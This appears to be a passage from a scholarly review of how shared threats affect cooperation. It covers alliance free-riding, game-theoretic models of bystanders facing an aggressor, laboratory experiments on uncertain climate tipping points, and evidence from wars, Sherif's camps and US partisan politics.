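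In Schweller's case of 1930s France, the country had good reason to fear Germany, but parts of the French right feared communism and the French left at least as much. This made an effective alliance with the Soviet Union hard to conclude. A buck-passer expects someone else to act and may change course when nobody does, but a divided state may not respond even then. Schweller's account also limits the old claim that outside danger unites a society, because the societies that most need unity may be the least able to achieve it.

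A government may also have more to fear from its own citizens or officers than from any foreign army. Steven David, in *Explaining Third World Alignment* (1991), argued that leaders in many poorer countries choose allies to protect their own hold on power, which he called "omnibalancing". Such a leader may side with a foreign rival to get help against a coup or a rebellion. Someone who looked only at foreign threats would predict the wrong alliance, or predict one where the leader preferred to keep the army at home. David's main cases were Egypt under Anwar Sadat and Ethiopia under Mengistu Haile Mariam.

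### Do states balance in practice?

European states formed coalitions against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. But scholars built balance-of-power theory largely on European history, so Europe is a poor test of how general the theory is. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested it elsewhere, using eight case studies of international systems covering more than 2,000 years. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers Greece, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia. Wohlforth, Little and their colleagues concluded that the record is inconsistent with any theory that such systems tend towards balance. Rising powers often went on to dominate, partly because their potential victims free-rode.

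Qin's conquest of its last six rivals in China, between 230 and 221 BC, shows how states can free-ride even when they share a threat. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, and then had to face Qin alone. Under balance-of-power theory, a state in Qi's position should see that it is next.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries great powers frequently formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate Europe, but did so much less often against the leading sea power. Greater concentrations of naval and economic power were followed by fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading state, and by more and larger alliances with it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Britain in the 19th century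 and the United States after 1945 were therefore powerful without being likely to conquer the other great powers. This fits Walt's emphasis on threat better than Waltz's emphasis on power.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Levy and Thompson asked whether states formed coalitions, while Wohlforth and colleagues asked mainly whether the system ended up balanced. Coalitions can form and lose, as several did against Napoleon before one won, and a system can stay balanced without one if a conqueror cannot govern what it has taken. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and thought that at most a weak version of the theory might survive. He wrote in his summary for Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), that such a version would have to separate the mechanisms Waltz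 described from his predictions about the whole system.

Geography also affects whether states balance against a threat. Europe's great powers were close together and had large armies, so a victory over one soon endangered the next. Qi could use its distance as an excuse to wait. The evidence therefore supports the view that states balance against a strong land power nearby, but it gives much less reason to expect them to balance against powerful states in general.

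### Allies who distrust each other

The free-riders described so far relied on their allies. Rivals who share only an enemy may not be able to do that, since either might be the other's next opponent. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler 2019) cites a count of 135 armed confrontations between allied states from 1816 to 2001. It presents a model in which the danger of fighting each other makes allies arm more.

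Three states have total resources of 1. Each divides its resources between arms and productive uses, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of all arms. Two of the states are allied against the third. If the alliance holds and wins, the allies divide the enemy's remaining resources in proportion to the arms each contributed. But the alliance collapses with probability *r*, and then all three states fight each other, so arms bought for the common fight also protect each ally from the other.

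Let *w* be the enemy's share of the resources, *r* the chance that the allies fall out, and K = w + r(1 − w). In equilibrium, the enemy loses with probability (1 + K)/3, which rises with *r*. Suppose the three states are equally rich. If the allies trust each other completely, each ally puts about 30% of its resources into arms, and the enemy loses only 44% of the time, despite facing two opponents as rich as itself. If the chance that they fall out is 25%, each ally puts in 37.5% and the enemy loses half of the time. If the chance is 50%, each ally puts in 46% and the enemy loses 56% of the time.

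Niou and Zeigler also show that some rivalry can leave the allies better off. They describe the gain in this example as considerable, but by their formula each ally's expected payoff rises by only about 1%, from about 0.123 to a peak of 0.125 when *r* is one in four. The gain is gone by the time *r* reaches one in two, and beyond that rivalry leaves the allies worse off than trust would. The extra arms hurt the enemy far more than they help the allies, because they use up resources that both sides could otherwise have kept.

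In the model, Olson's claim that the small exploit the great holds for unequal allies only if a break between them is unlikely enough. Suppose the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker 29% and the enemy 25%. With complete trust, the stronger ally commits about 37% of its resources and the weaker only about 1%, an extreme case of Olson's pattern. If the chance of a break is one in two, the stronger commits about 35% and the weaker almost 45%. The weaker ally has more to fear from a break, and the stronger can let it carry more of the burden. The weaker ally commits the larger share of its resources only when the chance of a break is above one in three.

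Olson's result therefore applies to allies who trust each other fairly well. Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted in 1966 that suspicion among allies could enlarge an alliance's forces, because each ally would then have private reasons to arm, though the allies would coordinate less well. Niou and Zeigler add that enough suspicion can also reverse which ally carries the heavier burden.

They suggest that their model explains why the Baltic states have raised their defence budgets as doubts have grown about American and NATO help. The fit is loose, because an ally in the model arms for fear that its partner may attack it, whereas Estonia worries that the United States may stay away. Olson and Zeckhauser's simpler point about losing free defence covers that case. The Gulf Arab states' support for Iraq in the 1980s fits the model better. They financed Saddam Hussein's war against Iran, but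 also formed a defensive alliance among themselves and moved closer to the United States in case he turned on them, as he did when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The model also assumes that if the allies fall out, neither can join the enemy against the other. This favours cooperation, because a state that feared its ally would side with the enemy might keep its forces at home or seek its own deal with the enemy first.

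Distrust encourages contributions in this model only because a tank that deters the enemy also deters the ally. Some common defences require states to share secrets, open their bases or give up weapons. Contributing in these ways makes a state more vulnerable to a rival partner, so distrust gives it another reason to hold back.

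## The case that cooperation fails when the threat is uncertain

Niou and Zeigler's allies distrust each other, but both know that the enemy threatens them. States often know less. A government that watches an aggressor attack its neighbour may not know whether it will be next. Governments may also agree that a danger threatens them all but not know how much joint effort would avert it. Either doubt can stop states from cooperating when they would gladly do so if they knew the facts.

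### Who will be next?

Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered its neighbours. It may have been free-riding, but it may also have had no way to tell that Qin would attack it too. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this kind of ignorance. The title comes from Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for other people.

The model has an attacker and two potential victims. The attacker knows what each conquest would be worth to it, b₁ for the first victim and b₂ for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The victims know only how likely each combination of values is. They also know that the attacker values the first victim at least as highly as the second, perhaps because it has a territorial claim there. Each attack costs the attacker c. The game then has three steps:

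1. The attacker decides whether to attack the first victim.
2. The first victim surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second state, so far only a bystander, decides whether to join.
3. Unless the two states have fought together, the attacker decides whether to attack the bystander, which must then surrender or fight alone.

A state loses ℓ if the attacker conquers it, and it loses d if it fights, whether or not it wins. The attacker beats a lone defender with probability p₁ and two defenders together with probability p₂. Che and colleagues assume that p₂ℓ + d < ℓ < p₁ℓ + d, so that fighting together is better than surrender and fighting alone is worse. Suppose ℓ is 10, d is 2, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3. A state then loses 10 if it surrenders, an average of 11 if it fights alone, and an average of 5 if it fights with a partner.

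The bystander decides after it has seen the first victim fight, so this is not a stag hunt. If the bystander knew it was next, it would join, and the first victim could count on its help and resist. Therefore only doubt about the attacker's aims can keep the two from fighting together.

If q is the chance that the bystander is next, the bystander loses 10q on average by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins if q is above 0.5. In general, the threshold is (p₂ℓ + d)/ℓ.

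The value of q depends on which attackers would have attacked the first victim. An attacker that expects the first victim to surrender will attack if b₁ is at least c, and will go on to attack the bystander if b₂ is also at least c. In the simplest case, every combination in which b₂ does not exceed b₁ is equally likely. Then 1 − c² of possible attackers have b₁ ≥ c, and (1 − c)² have b₂ ≥ c. The chance that an attacker who has struck once will strike again is therefore (1 − c)²/(1 − c²), or (1 − c)/(1 + c).

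| | Attack costs 0.2 | Attack costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being next after an unresisted attack** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Bystander's average loss if it stays out** | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| **Bystander's average loss if it joins** | 5 | 5 |
| **Possible outcomes** | Joint resistance | Division or joint resistance |

If an attack costs 0.5, the bystander can reasonably stay out. The first victim then surrenders because fighting alone would be worse, and the attacker can take one state after the other. If an attack costs 0.2, the bystander joins, and attacking is worthwhile only for an attacker willing to fight both states at once.

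Joint resistance is also an equilibrium at a cost of 0.5. Even an attacker who values both states at the maximum of 1 would then win only 0.6 on average from a war that costs 1, so nobody attacks. This equilibrium depends on the bystander being ready to interpret an attack, which should never happen, as a sign of wide ambitions. The payoffs don't require that interpretation. Che and colleagues also find an equilibrium between these two, in which some attackers go to war without knowing whether they will meet joint resistance. They suggest that Russia may have been in this position in 2022, expecting others to treat its invasion of Ukraine as a local dispute.

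### Why a costly attack can look like an exception

If the victims divide whenever division is possible, raising the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the share of possible attackers who attack from 22% to 75%, even though it makes every attack less profitable.

This is because the bystander judges its own danger by what the attack reveals about the attacker. When aggression does the attacker little harm, an attack reveals little except some desire for conquest, and the bystander may well be a target too. When aggression does the attacker great harm, the attacker must want the first victim badly, and few attackers want two states that badly. Che and colleagues count lost reputation and moral condemnation as part of this harm. Where conquest is almost unthinkable, people can therefore attribute an actual conquest to some special reason.

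In this example, the change happens when the cost reaches 1/3, where the chance of being next is exactly 0.5. Just below that cost, the threat of joint resistance deters everyone, but just above it, 89% of possible attackers attack. Raising the cost further deters some of them again, but attacks don't become as rare as they were at a cost of 0.2 until it reaches about 0.88. So penalties for aggression still work where bystanders would have stayed out anyway, but they do harm when they lead bystanders who would have joined the resistance to stay out.

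The attacker's known interest in the first victim has a similar effect. Suppose an attack costs 0.3. The bystander's chance of being next is then 0.54, and it joins. If everyone learns that the first victim has a strategic port worth an extra 0.2 to the attacker, that chance falls to just under 0.5 and the bystander can stay out. More attackers would now attack the first victim for its own sake, so an attack is weaker evidence of a wider plan. But if the attacker's interests in the two states tend to rise and fall together, an attack on one is stronger evidence of danger to the other.

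### What rhetoric and treaties change

An attacker benefits if bystanders see its first attack as exceptional, while the victim benefits if they see the attack as the start of a campaign. Che and colleagues model rhetoric as a public signal of whether the attacker values the first victim much more than the second. Suppose an attack costs 0.2 and the signal shows that the difference in value is larger than 0.5. The bystander's chance of being attacked next then falls from 0.67 to 0.36, and the bystander stays out. A signal that the two values are close has the opposite effect. Che and colleagues' example of the first kind of signal is Vladimir Putin's insistence that Ukraine has a unique place in Russian history. Volodymyr Zelenskyy sent the second kind when he warned European audiences that the weapons aimed at Ukraine were also pointed at its neighbours.

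The signal in the model is always true, so the result is less useful for understanding propaganda. An attacker who wants to take both states has good reason to claim a special grievance against the first. If all attackers make that claim, a careful bystander learns nothing from it. Che and colleagues suggest that such claims can still work on a bystander who wants to believe them, or who thinks that staying neutral will earn the attacker's goodwill. They compare the second case to Dutch neutrality, which had kept the Netherlands out of the First World War but did not stop Germany from invading in May 1940.

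Treaties change payoffs as well as beliefs. In the earlier case, an attack costs 0.2 and the two states would fight together. If the bystander signs a neutrality treaty with the attacker, and breaking it costs either side 0.2, attacking the bystander later is worthwhile only if b₂ is at least 0.4. The chance that the bystander is next therefore falls to 0.375, so it stays out and the first victim surrenders. The share of possible attackers who attack the first victim rises from 22% to 96%. The share who end up fighting or conquering the bystander also rises, from 22% to 36%, so the bystander is less safe than without the treaty. Che and colleagues compare this to the 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, which made it easier to see the attack on Poland as a limited war.

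A treaty between the two potential victims has the opposite effect. If an attack costs 0.5, a penalty of more than 1.67 for refusing to help makes the bystander help, even though it still thinks it is probably not next. No attacker then finds an attack worthwhile. The treaty's greatest advantage may be that the two states don't have to agree on what the attacker intends. But the model assumes the penalty is enforced, and no authority above states can enforce it.

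Protection for some states can also leave others exposed. Suppose a third state has promised to help the bystander if it is attacked later, and is certain to keep that promise. The bystander would then lose 5 instead of 10 in an attack. Even with a two-in-three chance of being next, it would lose 3.3 on average by waiting, compared with 5 by joining the first victim. The promise may also deter the later attack, which makes waiting even safer. Che and colleagues apply this argument to Ukraine, which was outside NATO while many of its neighbours were inside. They do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the invasion or that its members were indifferent to Ukraine.

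### Munich and Crimea

The paper's best-known example is the Munich Agreement of 1938. Hitler presented his demand for the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, as a limited grievance about the ethnic Germans who lived there. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, hoped conceding the region would prevent a wider war. Russia similarly justified its annexation of Crimea in 2014 with claims about local separatism and history, eight years before it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

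Che and colleagues use these two cases to illustrate their model, and neither tests it. Other explanations predict the same behaviour at Munich. Che and colleagues mention Ripsman and Levy's argument that Britain was mostly buying time to rearm. A government buying time already suspects that it may be next, so it is not held back by ignorance of the enemy's aims. Christensen and Snyder, discussed in the previous section, attribute the passivity of the 1930s to a belief that defenders had the advantage.

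Hindsight also affects which cases people remember, and Munich and Crimea stand out because larger wars followed. A fair test would include aggressors who took one territory and stopped, and would account for what other governments believed at the time. In the model, a bystander who stays out when an attack costs 0.5 is right two times out of three.

### Where is the threshold?

With some natural threats, nobody knows how close the danger is to becoming a catastrophe, whereas an attacker at least knows its own aims. Most research on this uncertainty concerns the climate, where warming might pass a threshold that causes, for example, a large ice sheet to collapse.

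A known threshold can make cooperation easier. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that when the catastrophe is bad enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. If ten countries must together cut emissions by 150 units and nine have done their share, the tenth country's contribution determines whether the catastrophe happens, much as in a weakest-link defence. If the threshold might lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, one country's effort changes the odds of catastrophe only slightly.

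In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to undo this effect. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each player could give the group up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Each chip given earned every player in the group €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold was either 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150, with every number equally likely. Before giving any chips, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

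An expensive chip costs the player who gives it €0.95, net of the €0.05 it returns. If the range is ten chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to that player. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The player gains by giving it only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In general, this threshold is the damage divided by the net cost of a unit of effort. The game resembles a stag hunt when the range is narrower than the threshold and is a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider. The group as a whole gains from the chip in every case. Even when the range runs from 100 to 200, the chip costs €1 and brings the ten players €2 in total.

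| Threshold | Worth of one more chip in reduced risk | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 if decisive | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145–155** | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140–160** | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135–165** | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100–200** | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

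In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was widened by five chips at each end, to 140–160, every group was certain to suffer the loss. The best of them gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. In the 100–200 treatment, one group reduced the chance of loss by 7% and the other nine did not reduce it at all.

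Pledges were least reliable on the wrong side of the dividing line, where the group most needed them. With the range at 100–200, the average pledge was 15.8 chips, slightly more than when the threshold was known, but the average contribution was 7.7. Players said afterwards that they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute.

Contributions did not fall to the zero that the theory predicts for selfish players, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap. The groups failed because even the lowest possible threshold was high, so moderate contributions achieved nothing.

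Uncertainty about the damage has a much smaller effect. Barrett and Dannenberg compared the two kinds of uncertainty in an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players who knew the threshold but not the size of the loss cooperated as well as players who knew both. This makes sense because a player whose chips are decisive still faces the same average loss from holding them back. Scientific disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore harm cooperation less than disagreement about when it would happen.

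### When even the odds are unknown

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew the range and that every number in it was equally likely. Real governments seldom know that much, so Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues added a condition in which players didn't know the odds (*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, 2014).

In one experiment, 180 students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total was below a threshold after the last round, all its players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the rest, a student who did not know the purpose of the task had distributed 52 balls among the 13 values, and a draw from these balls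 decided the threshold. These groups knew the procedure but not how many balls the student had assigned to each value.

Groups that knew the threshold paid €121 on average, and all ten reached it. Groups that knew only the odds paid €101, and groups that did not know even the odds paid €83. With a threshold of €120, two of the ten groups that knew only the odds would have succeeded, and none of the groups that did not know the odds would have.

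These averages make uncertainty look more harmful than it was in one respect. When the odds were known, a group that cooperated perfectly would have paid only €100, because saving the last few euros would have cost more than they were worth, and the average group paid almost exactly that. The theory predicts that purely selfish players would pay €40 at most. Uncertainty did make the groups less alike, with totals from €58 to €122. The further drop when players did not know the odds is also less certain than it looks from the averages. With ten groups in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues took into account how each group had started.

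In both uncertain conditions, groups that paid more in the first round also paid much more later (correlations of 0.72 and 0.78), but the targets players proposed were poor predictors of what they paid. The group with the lowest total paid €6 in the first round and €26 overall. Among the groups that did not know the odds, the one with the highest total paid €14 in the first round and €118 overall. When players did not know the odds, 40% said they had paid less than planned because others were paying little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

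Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early contributions are a credible signal because they cost something. That is plausible, but groups with more cooperative members would contribute more both early and late, so the correlation between early and later contributions does not show how much a good start would help a less willing group.

### Can early warnings help?

If a wide range of possible tipping points prevents cooperation, scientists might make cooperation possible by narrowing the range. Some natural systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point, and researchers hope to use such signs as an early warning. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a precise enough warning would lead states to cooperate. But each of their groups faced the same range throughout, so the experiment didn't test a warning that arrives after years of failed cooperation,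 as a real one would.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tried this with 240 people, mostly students, at the University of Western Australia. They used the same ten-round game with groups of six, but with amounts in dollars. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups were unexpectedly given a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

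| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of $120** | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| **$0–$240 throughout** | $101 | 42% | 30% |
| **Narrowed to $84–$156** | $109 | 38% | 40% |
| **Narrowed to $108–$132** | $124 | 61% | 70% |

The vaguer warning made no reliable difference. After the more precise one, players paid significantly more in the last five rounds than players who received no warning. So a group that starts out badly informed can still pay more later. The improvement in the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant, though Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would have confirmed it.

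The groups with the precise warning also paid too little. They could have made themselves completely safe by paying $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of disaster. Players seem to have treated the midpoint as a target.

Outside the laboratory, a warning may be false or never come. It is also likely to come late, because the surest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it, and by then there may be too little time to act. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold doesn't deter states enough, they need to create their own penalties. They cite the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that restricts trade with countries that don't join.

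### How far the experiments can be trusted

The players in these experiments were mostly students who stood to gain or lose a few tens of euros or dollars. States have far more at stake, more time to negotiate, and ways to punish each other that the players lacked, all of which could make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory. But it could also be harder for states, because the players were equally rich and equally exposed to the loss, had no old quarrels, and believed the experimenters about the range. Governments can dispute the range, and a government that wants to do less has a reason to favour estimates that put the threshold far away. The experiments are better evidence that a narrower range helps cooperation than of how narrow it would need to be for states.

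Uncertainty also does not always make cooperation collapse. A later experiment in Vienna followed Barrett and Dannenberg's design closely, but expensive contributions cost half as much and the players had no practice rounds. When the group's contributions were added together, 60% of groups reached a known threshold, and groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds still had a 50% chance of success on average. The difference was not statistically significant, and the players largely kept their pledges. But when every member had to reach the threshold individually, success fell from 90% with a known threshold to 15% with an uncertain one. Uncertainty may therefore do the most damage to weakest-link defences, where a common enemy is supposed to help most.

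Wider uncertainty can even increase contributions. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) considers five people who can each give one token towards a project that needs a minimum number of tokens. A person should give if the chance that their token is decisive exceeds its cost divided by the project's value to them. Suppose that ratio is 0.3. If everyone knows that the project needs three tokens, three people give. If it is equally likely to need two, three or four, a fourth person also gives, because their token has a one in three chance of being decisive. If it is equally likely to need any number from one to five, a token has only a one in five chance of being decisive, so nobody gives. But if the project is worth twice as much, so that the ratio is 0.15, all five give.

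McBride tested this with students in Los Angeles and found moderate support at best. When the project was worth three tokens to each player, widening the range from exactly three to anywhere from one to five reduced the average number of givers in later rounds from 2.67 to 2.30. When it was worth six tokens, the number rose slightly, from 3.43 to 3.56. In the seven sessions where the range changed partway through, contributions moved as predicted in four and in the opposite direction in three. People were more likely to give when they thought their token might be decisive, but many gave when, under the theory, they should not have.

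McBride's argument is consistent with Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line, because in both a player compares the cost of contributing with the value at stake multiplied by the chance that the contribution makes the difference. A larger loss can therefore make up for a smaller chance. If each player in Barrett and Dannenberg's game had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, even the 100–200 range would have been on the side of the line that favours cooperation. Doubt about the exact size of a catastrophe may do little harm to cooperation, but the average size people expect matters a great deal. States that expect a large enough disaster could have reason to act together even if they know only roughly where the threshold is, provided that each still trusts the others to do their part.

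## Whether threats that unite a group also unite rivals

Even when a threat is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, the parties still need to trust each other. Most of the evidence for the common-enemy effect comes from people who were already on the same side, yet those who cite it often assume that the threat will also create this trust.

This question matters more on some of the three views than on others. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's argument, defenders cooperate without goodwill because the attacker strikes whoever is unguarded, so it hardly matters whether they belong to one group. It matters more if states tend to free-ride, because a united nation can tax itself for its own defence without wanting to pay for anyone else's. And if states hold back because they doubt each other, a threat that makes people trust only their own side does little to help.

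### Contests between teams

The psychologist Gary Bornstein designed a game to test whether people cooperate more within their group when it is in conflict with another. In the ordinary version, three players each decide whether to contribute to their group. In the contest version, two teams of three play against each other, and each contribution also takes money from the other team.

Suppose a contribution costs 3 and gives each member of the contributor's team 2. In both versions, the contributor loses 1 and the team gains 3 in total. If the contribution also takes 2 from each of the three opponents, the six players together lose 3. A selfish player therefore has the same reason not to contribute in both versions, but contributions raise the six players' combined earnings only in the ordinary one.

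Weisel and Zultan report that in Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's 1994 comparison of the two versions, players contributed 27.2% of the time in the ordinary game and 54.7% in the contest. Teammates cooperated much more in the contest, but between the teams it was closer to an arms race. With the numbers above, if all six players contribute, the gains and losses cancel out and everyone ends up 3 poorer than if nobody had contributed.

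*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which competition between groups sharply increased contributions within them and raised average earnings, even though the groups changed every round. The rival groups earned more because members contributed more to their own group, not because the groups cooperated with each other.

Weisel and Zultan also found that the effect depends on how people understand the threat. They kept the payoffs of Bornstein's game and changed only the instructions. When the instructions described a contest between groups, conflict raised contributions from 33% to 55% among players with a cooperative disposition. When the instructions described the other team's choices as a threat to the individual player, conflict lowered contributions from 61% to 31%. In a later version, half the groups could chat before deciding. Groups that talked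 more about helping their own side contributed more, but talk of harming or beating the other side made no difference.

So people can cooperate with one another without hating their opponents, though some will harm those opponents anyway. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, some participants paid to reduce another group's earnings even though neither they nor their own group gained anything.

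### People who have lived through war

In *Conflict, sticks and carrots* (2012), Gneezy and Fessler compared the choices of elderly Israelis before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. In one game, a player proposed how to divide a sum of money and the other could accept or reject the offer. A rejection left both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer meant giving up money to punish unfairness. People were more willing to do this during the war. They were also more willing to reward generosity in another game, where the first player could send money that was tripled before it reached the second, who could return some of it. According to Live Science's *War's Cost*, second players in wartime returned only about a quarter of the amount sent if it was a few dollars, but one and a half times the amount sent if it was the full $50.

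A greater willingness to punish and reward could sustain cooperation after the initial enthusiasm fades. But the sample was only 50 people, and Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* that comparing dates cannot separate the war's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time.

*Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, a field experiment in Northern Ireland, found the opposite. It measured cooperation in two neighbourhoods before, during and after sectarian riots. Every kind of cooperation it measured fell during the riots, even donations to a primary school on the participants' own side, which fell by an average of £1.23. People may have cooperated less within their own group because they saw the riots as a danger to themselves more than to their community, but the experiment did not test this.

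Bauer and colleagues combined data from 16 studies of people exposed to war, most of which measured behaviour years after the fighting. People with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an overall index of cooperation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In experimental games, behaviour towards members of the participants' own group improved by about 0.25 standard deviations, equivalent to a move to the 60th percentile, while behaviour towards outsiders improved by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. There were only four estimates for outsiders, compared with 12 for the participants' own group.

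The most detailed evidence comes from Sierra Leone's civil war (1991 to 2002). In a survey of more than 10,000 households, people whose households had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. Eight years after the war, another team asked 586 adults to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. Direct victims of violence were 23 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly when that person came from their own village, but the team found no comparable difference when the person came from a distant one. Among 162 young street footballers, those who had seen more of the war gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards.

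The people in the distant village were not the enemy, and many of them had probably suffered too, since the war had reached the whole country. If sharing an enemy were enough to make people generous to each other, victims should have become more generous to them as well. The studies found no sign that victims became more generous to other victims outside their own group. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because the studies compare people who suffered more with people who suffered less, so they can't detect a change that affected everybody equally.

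In Tajikistan, the civil war of the 1990s divided villages, and neighbours fought each other. A survey and experiment with 426 adults 13 years later found that people exposed to violence trusted an anonymous fellow villager less. The effect was strongest where the opposing groups lived side by side. But people exposed to violence were more active in local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom they met there.

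Bauer and colleagues found effects of about the same size among victims of crime, so an enemy may not be necessary. Hardship or the need for mutual help might explain much of what looks like unity against an attacker. More cooperative people may also have been more likely to become victims, for instance because they joined a local defence force. Most of the studies tried to account for this, but none could rule it out.

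### Sherif's summer camps

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied groups that had become hostile to each other. Between 1949 and 1954, he and his colleagues ran three summer camps for boys of about 11 or 12, who did not know they were taking part in research.

At the first camp, Sherif tried using a common enemy to reduce hostility between two groups of boys. The staff had split the boys up and set the groups against each other. They then arranged a softball game between a combined team and boys from outside the camp. Hostility between the groups fell, but Sherif disliked the method because it replaced one conflict with another and could eventually lead to a larger one.

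At Robbers Cave in Oklahoma in 1954, he therefore relied on shared goals. Twenty-two boys formed two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and competed for prizes. They soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films only gave them more chances to fight. The staff then set up problems that required both groups to work together. The boys had to find out why the camp's water had stopped, pool their money to hire a film, and pull a stalled truck with a rope. Quarrels resumed after the early tasks, but by the end of the series the groups were mixing freely, and most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus.

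These tasks resemble the dike more than the pumps, since each group's effort was of little use without the other's. But Sherif did not entirely exclude a common enemy, because the staff blamed vandals for the water failure.

Gina Perry examined the archives and interviewed former campers for *The Lost Boys* (2018), and found that the staff had done more to stir up hostility than Sherif's account suggested. She also described a little-known 1953 camp, where the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. The staff damaged and stole belongings so that each group would blame the other, but the boys began to suspect the staff, who became an unplanned common enemy, and Sherif ended the study. In the 1970s, the psychologist Michael Billig had argued that the staff were effectively a third group with power over the other two.

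The Robbers Cave result is therefore suggestive at best. The two groups' quarrel was only days old, while rival states have much older ones. The adults could also create a problem and make sure that both sides were needed to solve it, and rival states have no authority above them that can do the same.

### Parties inside one country

American Democrats and Republicans are rivals, but they share a nationality and a government, so a threat should unite them more easily than it would unite two hostile states. Many writers have argued that the Soviet Union once united them and that China might do the same.

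Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested this idea in three ways. The first used speeches in Congress about 30 countries that had triggered 71 security crises for the United States since 1873. A computer program predicted each speaker's party from the words used, and greater accuracy indicated greater division. If crises united the parties, the program should have been less accurate during them. Its accuracy fell only slightly, and not consistently across the statistical models. A few crises before 1940 accounted for most of the effect, and recent crises have been associated with slightly more division.

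Myrick then used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap between the parties' approval of the president. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was not statistically significant. Crises that turned violent had somewhat longer effects. But even the unity that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not last, and within two years the gap was wider than it had ever been.

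Myrick surveyed 2,500 American adults and gave most of them a short report on the threat from China. When the report came from nonpartisan experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they considered China shrank to about a third of its usual size. When the same report came from the Trump administration, the gap doubled, because Republicans became more worried and Democrats didn't. The report didn't significantly reduce the parties' dislike of each other in either case.

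Yeung and Xu (2025), in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning attributed to Joe Biden. By then, both parties' leaders were describing China in similar terms. The warnings made supporters of both parties more willing to take a hard line, whoever issued them. Both parties shifted together, so the gap between them generally stayed the same. Their dislike of each other also stayed the same on all four measures. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, likewise found that a vivid foreign threat did not reduce polarisation by itself, but could if leaders of both parties agreed about it.

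These results, usually counted against the common-enemy effect, are evidence against the claim that threats make rivals like each other. But two parties that both want a larger military budget can pass one without feeling any differently about each other, and this is the kind of cooperation that matters between hostile states. Yeung and Xu's results show that a warning can increase support for a joint policy among people who still dislike each other just as much. That policy, though, was to be tougher on a third party, and neither side had to make concessions to the other.

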